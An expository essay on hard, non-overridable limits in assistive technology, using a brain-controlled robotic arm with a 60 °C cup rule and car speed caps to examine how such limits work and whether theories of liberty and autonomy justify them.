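# Hard Limits and User Autonomy in Assistive AI: Brain-Computer Interfaces and Cars

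## What a hard limit is and where it acts between intention and movement

A hard limit is a bound on a device's behaviour that the user cannot override while using it. An assistive device carries out actions that its user has decided on but cannot perform alone, or cannot perform as safely alone. A hard limit on such a device can prevent an injury, but it can also stop the user from carrying out a decision. Both effects are easy to see in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn measured brain activity into commands for a device, and in cars that help with driving.

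A woman with paralysed arms might use a BCI to control a robotic arm on her wheelchair. The arm can lift a cup to her mouth, but if a sensor in the gripper measures a temperature above, say, 60 °C, the arm stops 20 cm from her face whatever she commands. Similarly, a car could stay at 50 km/h on a road with that speed limit even when the driver presses the accelerator further. These are hard limits because neither machine has a button to override them. With such a button, each would be an overridable limit, which the device enforces only until the user deliberately lifts it.

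The car is a strict version of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a system that detects the speed limit and then warns the driver, resists the accelerator or caps the speed. The arm is hypothetical, but most of its parts exist. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of implanted interfaces, lists a 2012 study in which a 58-year-old woman, paralysed since a stroke, drank coffee with a brain-controlled arm in four of six attempts. JACO, a commercial arm that people usually steer with their wheelchair's joystick, already has no-go areas around the user's body. *JACO Assistive Robotic Device*, by Campeau-Lecours, Maheu and colleagues, describes a "stop zone" that no part of the arm may enter and a "slow" zone where it loses speed. For heat, Kinova's *Jaco Assistive robot user guide* warns against handling hot objects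 directly with the arm, which is an instruction rather than a limit because it doesn't change what the arm will do.

### From intention to movement

To get her coffee, the woman imagines moving her own arm to the left. Electrodes in her brain or on her scalp record the electrical activity that goes with the attempt. A program called the decoder estimates what she intends from this activity and outputs a command, such as a direction and a speed. Other software may then alter the command. Finally, a controller works out how each joint must turn, and the motors turn it. An engineer at the implant company Neuralink gives much the same account in Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm*, which follows a paralysed mechanic named Alex Conley. Engineers first had to fit the decoder to Conley through daily practice sessions with a virtual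 task on a screen.

Such implants remain experimental. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that US regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support a later application to sell the implant (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). An electroencephalogram (EEG) cap, which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, avoids surgery but gives a less reliable signal.

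Electrodes do not measure intentions, so the decoder has to infer them. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee et al., 2025) describes the signals as noisy, low in bandwidth and variable, both between people and within one person. Decoders therefore make mistakes, some more often than others. EEG decoders, for example, confuse imagined movements of the left and right hand more often than those of the feet and tongue.

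*Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) explains why this unevenness matters. It models a robot that receives a stream of decoder outputs and commits at each moment to the goal that looks most likely so far. If every goal produces a different pattern of outputs, evidence accumulates, and the expected time spent on a wrong goal stays below a fixed ceiling however long the task runs. If two goals produce the same pattern, further outputs can't distinguish them, and errors grow in proportion to time, even if the decoder is right 90% of the time overall. For the woman with the cup, a decoder that does well except at telling "towards my mouth" from "back to the table" is much worse than its overall score implies.

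In the simulation, five artificial decoders all had 50% accuracy with four possible goals, yet the accumulated penalty for pursuing wrong goals ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. The example with real EEG separates accuracy from this penalty less clearly. Two decoders tied at 35.1% accuracy on one set of trials and differed 9.6-fold in penalty on another, but on that second set the better decoder was also more accurate, at 48.3% against 34.7%. The proof also assumes a fixed goal and independent readings, and a user who changes her mind or grows tired would break those assumptions.

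In a car that assists its driver, the early part of the chain is short and nearly certain. A sensor measures how far the driver has pressed the pedal, and the car needs no statistical model to interpret that measurement. Its reading of the road is less certain, because a camera can miss a sign and a map can be out of date. The driver still has to watch the traffic, whereas a self-driving car does the whole driving task, at least on some roads, and the person inside supplies a destination instead of pressing a pedal. A speed cap in a self-driving car therefore limits the car's own driving program, since the passenger gives no accelerator command for the cap to block.

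### Where a limit can act

The earliest place a limit can act is the list of commands, since a person can only ask for what the interface has a command for. Sometimes designers leave an option out deliberately. Earlier versions of FRIEND, a wheelchair-mounted arm, allowed drinking only through a straw for safety reasons, according to *Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking*. More often the technology is the cause. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) examined 66 papers and found that systems based on imagined movements of distinct limbs tended to use four commands or fewer, possibly because decoders struggle to separate more. About a fifth of the papers tested only systems that accept commands at set intervals, which also limits when a person can act.

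*Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated brain-controlled wheelchair tested with two able-bodied volunteers. The chair had three mental commands, Forward, Left and Right, but none for reversing or stopping. It stopped after ten seconds without a Forward command. A user who needed a break called out "stop", which paused the decoder while the chair continued along its current path with obstacle avoidance still running.

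The same wheelchair had a limit inside the interpretation of the signal. It used shared control, an arrangement in which the user's commands and the machine's own commands together determine what the device does. A laser scanner found openings wide enough for the chair, and software gave each command a probability from the surroundings alone. It then multiplied that figure by the decoder's probability for the same command:

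P(C) = P_EEG(C) × P_env(C)

The chair carried out the command with the highest product. With a wall on the right and openings ahead and to the left, Right has a probability of zero based on the surroundings, and Forward and Left have 0.5 each. If the decoder puts Right at 0.7, Forward at 0.2 and Left at 0.1, multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives 0, 0.10 and 0.05, so the chair goes forward. Someone who wanted to turn to the wall, perhaps to look at a picture, could not do so by concentrating harder, because any number times zero is zero. To the user this would look like a decoding error, so they might never learn that a limit had blocked the command. The filter assumes that the user wants to move smoothly forward without stopping or reversing, which is a fair guess in a corridor but a poor one in a living room.

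Later in the chain, software can leave the reading unchanged and alter the command instead. Both running examples act at this stage. A safety filter is a program that checks each command and changes it if it would lead to a state defined as unsafe. JACO has a simpler, related feature for people with strong spasms. The arm speeds up only gradually, so a sudden jerk of the hand moves it little, but it still stops at once when the user lets go.

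Corrections can also steer a device towards a goal. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) paired an EEG decoder with an AI copilot, a program that infers the user's goal and helps to steer the device towards it. A camera gave the copilot a view of the scene, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). According to the supplement to the study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the robotic arm grasped a block automatically once it came within 2.54 cm of the block's centre, and the engineers confined the arm to a six-sided area of the table for safety. Under an early version of the grasping rule, which also weighed the direction of the user's command, the arm once picked up the wrong block.

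Not every correction is a limit, though. A common form of shared control, which Farhadi and colleagues set out, blends the person's command with the machine's:

u_final = (1 − α) u_human + α u_AI

Here α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine has full control. Suppose α is 0.5, and the woman commands 20 cm/s towards her face while the software commands 10 cm/s away from it. The cup still approaches her face at 5 cm/s. A hard limit would have to bring that speed to zero at the boundary, no matter how fast she commanded the cup to move.

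A limit on movement also cannot correct a goal that the decoder misread. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) decoded a goal once from each recorded monkey brain signal, then let a simulated arm complete the grasp using camera images. This spares the user from steering, but a misread goal can persist for the whole action even when every movement is smooth and within bounds. The 20 cm rule would prevent a scald but would not correct the choice of the wrong cup. For that, the woman needs a way to revise the goal or a veto, a signal that cancels an action the device is taking or about to take.

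The last place a hard limit can act is at the start, before any movement begins. In the UCLA experiments, each trial began only after someone pressed a button that allowed movement. While the JACO arm is folded in its rest position, it responds only to the command that wakes it. In cars, the familiar example is the alcohol interlock, which keeps the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test.

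### Physical limits and programmed limits

Some bounds are built into the hardware and need no program. JACO's designers kept the arm light and its motors weak so that a collision would do little harm, and they shaped the wrist so that it can't trap a limb. The arm can hold about 1.6 kg at middle reach. These bounds still apply when a sensor fails, and nobody can remove them by changing a setting.

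A Kinova-approved installer enters the zones around the user's body at set-up, along with speed limits. The user can raise or lower the speed from the joystick, but none of the default buttons removes a zone. A zone is therefore a hard limit for the user, although a technician with a laptop can change it like any other setting. An engineer also chose the weak motors, but changing that limit would require a new machine. Changing a zone only requires entering a new number, which a user can reasonably ask for.

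Programmed limits can be far more selective than weak motors, which restrict the arm equally whether it is carrying hot coffee or cold water. The arm in the running example stops only for the coffee. JACO's zones are less selective, and Campeau-Lecours and colleagues present them as a compromise, because a zone that keeps the arm off the user's face also keeps her from scratching her forehead with it. The drawback is that selective limits depend on sensors and assumptions. JACO's zone software assumes that the base of the arm stays still relative to the wheelchair and the user, and it ignores the tilt of an optional lift beneath the arm, so Kinova warns owners to watch for collisions when the lift is down. Similarly, a speed cap that only cuts engine power can fail on a steep descent, because gravity can still accelerate the car past the limit.

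### Autonomy, freedom, agency and automation

People use "control" and "autonomy" for several things that a limit can affect separately. User autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons and values. Freedom to choose depends on which options are open, and philosophers dispute how to count them. The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action, and it can differ from actual control. Automation is the share of the task that the machine does by itself. Researchers use these words loosely. Farhadi and colleagues write "shared autonomy" for shared control, and Campeau-Lecours and colleagues use a user's "autonomy" to mean something close to independence, the number of tasks that person can do without help.

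Suppose the woman has a system like the one Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2017) describe in *An Intention-Driven Semi-autonomous Intelligent Robotic System for Drinking*. She chooses a drink with a single command, and the robot does the rest: it finds the drink, grasps it and brings it to her mouth. Last month she spilled a hot cup on herself and asked the installer for the 60 °C limit. This morning the arm stops before her coffee reaches her mouth, and she is annoyed. The limit narrows her freedom to choose. It may also weaken her sense of agency, since *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* describes the feeling of control as coming from a match between the intended and the actual result. Her autonomy is not obviously smaller, because she considered the limit and chose it herself, although last month's decision may not reflect what she wants this morning.

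If a care home imposed the same limit without consulting her, the arm would stop at the same point, the same option would be missing, and the robot would do the same share of the work. She might even feel the same irritation. But the arm's behaviour would now follow the care home's reasons instead of hers.

The feeling can also mislead in the other direction. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people's sense of having acted through a BCI depends most on what they see. If software quietly turns a misread command into the movement she wanted, she may well feel that she did it all herself. Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore not enough to establish that they are.

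Anyone setting or judging a limit should first ask whether it restricts the user at all, because a limit on something nobody would want to do needs little defence. A limit that does restrict someone needs a justification. Even with a good one, people still have to decide how firm the limit should be, from a warning through resistance and an overridable block to an absolute one, and who may set, lift and contest it. Engineers then have to build the limit so that it changes the user's command as little as possible, whether in a BCI with uncertain readings or in a car whose speed also endangers other people. Once the device is in daily use, someone has to measure whether its users have lost control.

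## Telling whether a limit on the device restricts its user

Without her robotic arm, the woman in the running example cannot drink unless someone holds the cup for her. With the arm and its 60 °C rule, she can drink water or lukewarm coffee by herself, but not hot coffee. Without the rule, the arm would also bring her hot coffee. A working arm of her own could do all this and also lift a full saucepan, which is too heavy for an arm like JACO. The limited arm gives her more options than no robotic arm, but fewer than the same arm without the rule. Whether the rule restricts her therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison, a difficulty called the baseline problem.

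Whether a speed cap restricts drivers depends on what they could do without it. Most drivers already own a car that can do 60 km/h on a 50 km/h road, and a cap would take that ability away. But if a licensing authority let a man with slow reactions drive only with a cap, the cap would allow him to drive when he would otherwise have to take the bus.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that people are unfree when others deliberately prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. "Mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom," he wrote, so a man who cannot read because he is blind has not been coerced. By this definition, the woman's paralysis did not make her unfree. The 60 °C rule is different, because an installer entered it and could delete it. But "otherwise" could mean without the rule or without the people who built the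 arm, in which case she would have no coffee at all.

Berlin met the same difficulty with poverty. No law stops a poor man from buying bread, and whether he counts as unfree depends on a theory about whether other people's arrangements made him poor. Engineers chose the arm's weak motors for safety, so it is similarly unclear whether the woman is unfree to lift the saucepan or just has a weak arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes two ways to decide. On a causal view, a person is unfree whenever someone else's action causes the inability. On a moral responsibility view, someone must also be morally responsible for it.

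The causal view doesn't obviously settle whether the weak motors restrict her, because the engineers who made the arm weak also made the arm. The responsibility view also requires judging what other people owe her. Sample, Aunos and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–computer interfaces and personhood*, note that a United Nations convention on disability obliges signatory states to study, develop and make available technologies for mobility and communication. If a state owes her an arm that can manage ordinary housework, supplying a weaker one might restrict her even though it takes nothing away.

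The most useful way to judge a limit is to compare the device with the same device without that limit, because this isolates the limit's effect. Comparing a limited assistive arm with no arm shows whether the arm is worth having, but a manufacturer could use that comparison to defend almost any limit, since even a badly restricted arm is better than none. If a software update adds a limit to a device that a user has already arranged their life around, what the device could do before the update also matters.

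The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom has three parts: who is free, from what, and to do what. "The rule restricts her" omits what the rule keeps her from doing. A complete claim would be that the 60 °C rule prevents the woman from bringing 65 °C coffee to her mouth without help, which she could do with the same arm if it didn't have the rule.

### Four accounts of what the user loses

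Even people who agree on the comparison can disagree about what the woman has lost. In *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011), Philip Pettit contrasts three standards for a free choice. Thomas Hobbes requires that the option the person prefers be available. Berlin requires that every option be available, including those the person doesn't want. Pettit also requires that nobody have the power to block any of them.

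Suppose the woman likes her coffee lukewarm. By Hobbes's standard, the 60 °C rule doesn't reduce her freedom. By Berlin's standard it does, though possibly by a tiny amount, because otherwise people could free themselves from any restriction by learning not to mind it, and a contented slave would be free.

The speed cap removes an option that the law had already made risky. In an ordinary car, a driver can rush a bleeding passenger to hospital at 70 km/h and pay the fine afterwards, but the cap rules out that combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of Berlin's kind of freedom measure it by which combinations of actions other people prevent and how likely those people are to intervene.

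A limit that the user requested is harder to classify. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person who locks the door from the inside and destroys the key is unable to leave but not unfree to leave. The woman who asked for the 60 °C rule after a spill seems to be in the same position, at least until she wants the rule deleted and the installer refuses.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum start instead from capability, meaning what a person is able to do and be. Sen compared someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. Paralysis reduces capability just as a locked door does, so the arm greatly increases the woman's freedom, even with the rule. How much the rule takes away depends on how finely one describes her options. If what matters is drinking coffee unaided, she loses nothing, since she can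 wait ten minutes, but if what matters is drinking it the way she likes it, she loses that capability entirely. For the driver, a cap adds a few minutes to most journeys and hardly affects the ability to get around. Counting capabilities also gives the same result whether the woman requested the rule or a care home imposed it, and Sen treated the process of choosing as a separate aspect of freedom.

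For Pettit, a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if that power is never used. He calls this domination. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do a great deal, but only while the master stays kind, and so is not free. Berlin, by contrast, had accepted that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a wide area of freedom, because he separated how far a government interferes from who governs. On Pettit's view, a brain-controlled arm with no limits could still leave its user unfree if the manufacturer can add one overnight by remote update and answers to nobody. A speed cap that holds drivers to 50 km/h need not dominate them if voters can repeal it and courts can review it.

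Critics reply that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free, because a stranger with a knife could always interfere. They would consider how likely interference is instead, so a manufacturer with a long record of not interfering with its robotic arms would be a small threat. This objection seems weaker for an assistive device, because the manufacturer, unlike the stranger, has a standing power over the one thing that lets this woman drink by herself.

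The fourth account concerns autonomy. Berlin used the term "positive freedom" for the wish to be one's own master, moved by one's own reasons and purposes. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, likewise ties autonomy to a person's own reasons. The philosopher John Christman looks at how a desire arose, asking whether the person had other reasonable options, knew of them, and weighed them without being manipulated. By that test, the woman who asked for the rule after thinking about her burns acted autonomously, and so did a driver who asked for a speed cap because he knows he speeds when he is late.

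People's explanations don't reliably show whose reasons led to a choice. Cavalli describes experiments at Lund University in which participants picked the photo of the face they found most attractive, and the experimenters handed them a different one. Most didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made.

Berlin also saw a danger in positive freedom. He accepted that stopping a man for his own good differs from claiming that the man's "real" self wanted to be stopped and so nobody coerced him, a claim he called a "monstrous impersonation". BCIs make this claim unusually easy to make, because the decoder already has to guess what the user wants. It must guess whether she meant left or right to make the arm work. It does not need to guess whether she would still want the coffee if she were wiser, but a designer could put both guesses into the same program and describe the output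 as her intention.

The accounts disagree most clearly when the limit stays the same and its origin changes:

| Account | The woman requested the 60 °C rule and can cancel it | A care home imposed the rule | The law caps every car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Probably no restriction | Restricts her | Restricts the driver |
| Real capability | Costs her hot coffee, if that matters | Costs her the same | Costs little on most journeys |
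| No unchecked power | No restriction | Restricts her, unless she can contest it | Depends on whether lawmakers answer to drivers |
| Acting on one's own reasons | No restriction | Restricts her | Depends on whether the driver accepts the cap |

### Limits that never activate

A careful driver might own a capped car for ten years without the cap ever activating. The question of whether he has lost anything resembles one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised in 1969 about moral responsibility. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) gives a version of Frankfurt's thought experiment. A mechanism in someone's brain would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She decides rightly for her own reasons, so the mechanism stays idle. She could not have decided otherwise, but she still deserves praise because the mechanism played no part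 in her decision.

They treat a locked room the same way. A man who stays in a room without knowing the door is locked stays freely, because he could have got up to check the door and freely chose not to. They argue that it would be peculiar if his freedom in staying depended on what he would have found.

Persson and Savulescu build on this mechanism to imagine the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's mind and can change a decision within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. It doesn't prevent petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and acceptable only to prevent something worse. They concede that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break laws.

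The bioethicist John Harris had already objected to this kind of project in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He took a line from *Paradise Lost*, where God describes humans as "free to fall", and argued that doing good is a choice only for someone who could do wrong: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he replies directly to Persson and Savulescu with two cases of losing an ability one never uses. He imagines that the authorities have cancelled a woman's passport without telling her, and that the God Machine erases his own knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. Harris thinks both have plainly lost something, even if she never travels and he never again needs to speak Italian.

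Persson and Savulescu make a good case that a person can act freely, and earn credit for it, without having had an alternative, but the alternative can still have value. John Locke, whom Harris cites, said that a man who is content to stay in a locked room stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Similarly, a careful driver whose car is limited to 50 km/h keeps to that speed by choice, but he can no longer drive faster to reach a hospital in an emergency.

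Harris's point about virtue applies better to the car than to the coffee, since drinking hot coffee wrongs nobody and resisting it earns no credit. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* adds that people under the machine seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for abstaining. Similarly, on a road full of capped cars, careful and reckless drivers all go 50. Whether that is a reason against designing out wrongdoing, a practice the legal scholar Roger Brownsword has examined, is a question about justification.

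Both devices also differ from the God Machine, which changes the decision itself. A speed cap or the 60 °C rule leaves the decision alone and blocks the movement. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* draws this distinction, noting that someone who has lost only freedom of action may keep the same motives but be unable to act on them. The woman still wants her coffee, and she usually knows that something has stopped the movement.

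Her knowledge of the limit matters, because the man in the locked room stays freely only if the lock plays no part in his decision. A woman who knows that her arm won't bring her hot coffee may stop making it. The arm's log then shows no blocked commands, even though the rule has changed what she does every morning. Counting blocked commands therefore can't show whether users don't miss what a limit rules out or have learned to work around it.

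Robert Sparrow's *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013) draws on Pettit to reach a harsher conclusion. A machine that can rewrite a decision to commit murder could rewrite any other decision too, so Sparrow argues that it dominates even people whose minds it never alters and removes their freedom altogether. He makes an exception for people who alter themselves, for whom he says the worst outcome is "the tyranny of an earlier self over a later self".

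How far this carries over depends on what else the limiting mechanism could do. A mechanical stop that keeps a car below a fixed speed can do nothing else to the driver, but a software cap that the manufacturer can reset remotely, to 30 km/h or to zero, is more like the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review their machine, which would put at least some check on whoever sets its limits.

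### Leaving the means to the machine

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by letting the device decide only how to do things, while the user decides what to do. Richter (2026) offers a theory of this kind in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, with three levels adapted from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Richter calls all three "autonomy", but at the lower two he also describes automation.

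At the operational level, a system chooses the means to a given end, as driver-assistance systems do. At the strategic level, it chooses or ranks ends within a wider goal, as a self-driving car does when it takes a detour to avoid traffic. Moral autonomy means recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting, and only persons have it. People keep moral responsibility, but within certain limits they can hand a machine almost all responsibility for operational matters. They can hand over responsibility for strategic matters only in part, and only while someone can interrupt the process.

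Richter argues that designers may delegate the lower two levels to a BCI if the patient's autonomy stays the same or increases. A speech BCI that uses AI to help select letters meets this condition because it restores communication. A pacemaker works at the operational level without compromising anyone's moral autonomy. Delegation becomes a problem when the system changes or ranks goals in ways the patient cannot understand, assess, challenge or interrupt.

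Now suppose the woman has thought about the risk. She has drunk her coffee at 65 °C for thirty years, knows what a burn is like, and would rather risk one than drink it cooler. The 60 °C rule looks operational, since it sets no goal for her and governs only how close a hot object may come to her. Her moral autonomy, as Richter defines it, is intact because she still recognises her reason as her own, but the rule stops her from doing what she decided to do.

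Richter could answer that the rule fails his condition because it reduces her autonomy. That seems right, but then the condition alone decides the case and the level makes no difference. He could also answer that a rule ranking safety above her wishes is really strategic. In that case she must be able to challenge or interrupt it, which a hard limit rules out while she is using the arm. The off switch he suggests for some situations wouldn't help, because it stops a device from doing something unwanted, and her complaint is that the arm won't do something she wants.

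His discussion of an implant that predicts epileptic seizures comes closer to what the woman with the cup needs, though she has plenty of time to think. The implant should intervene by itself when there is no time to think, and a patient who has enough information and understands the consequences should be able to override it.

Another of Richter's examples suggests that keeping the lower levels is not enough for someone to be free. A robber demands a wallet, and the victim weighs his options and perhaps claims not to have one. In Richter's terms the victim acts with strategic autonomy, though few people would say the robber left him free. Friedrich and colleagues' model of autonomy, which Richter finds too demanding, captures the woman's loss more directly. One of its three components is control, the ability to make sure that one's intended actions happen.

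### When the device is part of the body

The discussion so far has treated the arm as a tool. If it has become part of the woman's body, the baseline for judging a limit changes. Stopping it would then be like holding down a natural arm, and the fact that she once had no arm would not justify that. Cavalli's view lends this some support, since he holds that autonomy depends on brain, body and surroundings together, rather than residing in a mind that merely uses them.

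In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) examine an opposing argument about brain stimulators that read brain activity and adjust their own output. People usually hold rights against others, and it is doubtful that they can hold rights against themselves. If a stimulator and its user form a single agent, the stimulator may therefore be unable to infringe the user's rights, even if it alters her mental states in ways she never agreed to. The argument matters only if such a device could be a moral agent, which philosophers dispute.

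Neither argument settles the case of the arm, because a stimulator acts on the mind, while the 60 °C rule acts on a cup. More importantly, someone other than the user wrote the rule. Tesink and colleagues argue that when a doctor stimulates a patient's brain without consent, it is the doctor who infringes the patient's rights, using the equipment to do so. A care home that enters a rule into a woman's arm likewise acts through the arm, however much the arm has become hers.

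How closely a device is integrated with the body does not settle whether a limit restricts its user. Integration makes a limit harder to escape. Richter notes that a user can switch off an implant but cannot easily undo the surgery. But an implant and an EEG cap could drive the same arm under the same rule, and the rule would stop the woman from getting her coffee with either device. How integrated the device feels does not settle the question either, since a patient with Parkinson's disease may move better with a stimulator and still feel alienated from it.

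Where people draw the line between a person and an aid can affect that person's legal rights, as two Spanish court cases recounted by Sample and colleagues show. Two people with locked-in syndrome, an almost total paralysis, went to court to regain the right to vote. One had recovered movement in a finger and could communicate through a computer, and the court restored the right. The other could only blink and depended on a human helper, and did not get it back. The helper might have manipulated the message, whereas the computer appeared to pass on the person's own will. It is reasonable to assume this of a keyboard, but riskier to assume it of a device with an AI copilot or a programmed limit, because other people's decisions are already in the software.

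### Questions to ask of a limit

The following questions help to separate a limit on the machine from a restriction of the person:

1. What could the user do if this limit alone were gone?
2. Did somebody impose the limit, and could somebody remove it?
3. Does the user value the missing option, or has the user changed habits to avoid the limit?
4. Did the user choose the limit for reasons of their own, and do they still accept it?
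5. Who can change the limit, and does that person have to answer to the user?

A limit restricts only the machine if removing it would not let the user do anything they could want. JACO's gradual acceleration comes close to this for a person with spasms, because it mostly suppresses unintended jerks.

The 60 °C rule stops the woman from drinking her coffee hot, which she misses. An installer entered the rule at her request and can delete it. As long as she accepts the rule and the installer would remove it if she asked, it limits the arm and serves her own purposes. If she asks the installer to remove it and the installer refuses, the rule restricts her from then on. If a care home imposed the rule for her own good, that would be paternalism, and the rule would restrict her from the first day.

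A 50 km/h speed cap restricts a driver who could otherwise go faster, didn't ask for the cap and can't lift it. It restricts him even if he would want to exceed 50 km/h only in an emergency and the cap never takes effect. He can contest the cap if a legislature imposed it, but hardly at all if the manufacturer imposed it alone. In a self-driving car, the same cap restricts the passenger only if the car would otherwise let him choose to go faster.

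## Deciding whether a restriction is justified

Suppose the woman with the robotic arm now wants her coffee at 65 °C, and the installer refuses to delete the 60 °C rule. He may fear that she will spill the coffee on someone else, or that she will burn herself. He may doubt that the arm is carrying out the command she meant, or that she is well enough to decide. He could call any of these concerns "safety", but each needs its own evidence, and some would justify only a much weaker limit than the one on her arm.

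### Harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that only preventing harm to others can justify forcing an adult to do or not do something. He thought the adult's own good was a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them. Philosophers call this the harm principle.

Risk to other people is a good reason for speed limits, because a speeding driver endangers pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to that risk. It is a weak reason for the 60 °C rule, which protects only the woman's own face and still lets the arm swing a hot cup over a child on her lap. An installer worried about the child would slow the arm whenever another person was close, or require a lid.

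He could reply that a burn would take up a nurse's afternoon. But almost any injury burdens someone else, and if that were enough to justify a restriction, the harm principle would protect very few choices. Mill counted such burdens only when a person breaks a definite duty to someone else, as a policeman does by being drunk on duty.

### The case for a speed limiter that drivers cannot override

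Even if the state may forbid speeding, it doesn't follow that the state may make speeding impossible. *Need for speed?* (2024) argues for that further step. It defends a law requiring hard speed limiters in cars. The argument rests on what it calls the Principle of Required Prohibition, under which the state ought to regulate how companies design and make a product if four conditions hold:

1. Regulation can significantly reduce the harm that users do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm among people who obey the law.
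2. That use ought to be illegal.
3. The regulation leaves every significant lawful use possible.
4. No other feasible method would prevent the harm more efficiently.

For condition 1, field trials suggest that limiters would prevent many deaths, but limiters could also cause some, because a driver who pulls out to overtake may need extra speed to get back in before an oncoming car arrives. Jamson, Chorlton and Carsten (2012) studied this in a driving simulator in *Could Intelligent Speed Adaptation make overtaking unsafe?* According to *Need for speed?*, drivers adapted by overtaking less. Jamson and colleagues also proposed a system to help drivers judge gaps in oncoming traffic, so they evidently did not think this adaptation was enough. Tampering could also reduce the benefit, as it does with mopeds, although most moped owners do not tamper with the limiter and a car's software is harder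 to alter.

Condition 2 is easy to accept for speeding, and the argument works with whatever speed limits the reader thinks are right. But a real limiter enforces the posted limit, including a temporary one left up by mistake after roadwork ends.

Condition 3 is open to doubt because the proposal exempts police cars, ambulances and fire engines, but not a private driver taking a bleeding passenger to hospital. Where courts excuse speeding in an emergency, speeding on that trip may be a lawful use, and an absolute cap would prevent it. A defender of the cap has to argue that such trips are too rare to matter. That is plausible in a city where an ambulance comes in eight minutes, but less so in a remote valley.

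On condition 4, *Need for speed?* concedes that nobody can be sure there is no better method, but points out that a great deal of speeding persists despite cameras, warning signs and driver education. The wording of this condition favours the absolute cap. If an overridable limiter that recorded every override saved nearly as many lives, it would leave drivers freer, but it would not count against the absolute cap because it would not be more efficient. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* sets out similar conditions for when a person must use a safety technology, but adds that the technology must not burden that person excessively. The price of a limiter is unlikely to do so, since *Need for speed?* puts the hardware at €186 to €249 per car. The loss of freedom is harder to measure, and the four conditions include it only where the restriction removes a significant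 lawful use.

The article supports its principle with a thought experiment in which engineers invent a cheap computer for assault rifles that blocks shots at innocent people but lets the owner fire at an attacker. The article argues that the state should then ban rifles without the computer, because owners would lose only the ability to do something illegal. An owner who wants an unrestricted rifle but would never misuse it has a weak complaint, like someone who wants a laboratory capable of making weapons-grade anthrax but has no plans to make any. The article applies the same argument to cars that can break the speed limit. A bullet is more likely to kill than an extra 10 km/h, but drivers speed far more often than rifle owners shoot at people.

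The imaginary computer never makes mistakes, and this matters more than the difference in deadliness. If it sometimes mistook an attacker for an innocent person, it could block a lawful shot and the owner could die as a result, so condition 3 would fail. A speed limiter that misreads a sign usually delays its driver by a few minutes, although a sudden 30 km/h cap on a motorway would be dangerous. The analogy therefore holds only if the limiter's errors are rare or do little harm.

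The principle does not support the 60 °C rule. Drinking hot coffee is legal, should be legal and harms nobody else, and the rule prevents this lawful use of the arm. *Need for speed?* notes that the principle arguably gives no reason to ban cigarettes or alcohol, but the paper also considers some more interventionist principles defensible. Justifying a rule that protects the woman from herself would require one of those principles.

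### Moral agency and gradual extension

In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) compares two imaginary communities. On the East Coast, people have a say in the rules and can obey or break them. On the West Coast, well-meaning regulators use technology to make wrongdoing impossible. The West Coast is safer, but its inhabitants lose the ability to do something because they recognize it as right. Brownsword ties human dignity to that ability, but he does not rank it above survival, since people must be alive to live morally.

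A speed cap passed by a legislature removes only part of what Brownsword values. Drivers can no longer choose to respect the limit, but they can still argue and vote about what it should be.

*Need for speed?* answers him partly with arguments from the philosopher Jilles Smids, who had already made a moral case for compulsory limiters. Smids grants that a limiter takes away some opportunities for self-restraint, but argues that drivers still decide when to overtake, how closely to follow and whether to pay attention, and each of those decisions can hurt someone. He also argues that saving thousands of lives justifies a small loss of moral agency. *Need for speed?* adds its own hypothetical example of cars that could smash through the barriers protecting pedestrian streets. Such cars would give drivers one more temptation to resist, but nobody thinks that is a reason to build them.

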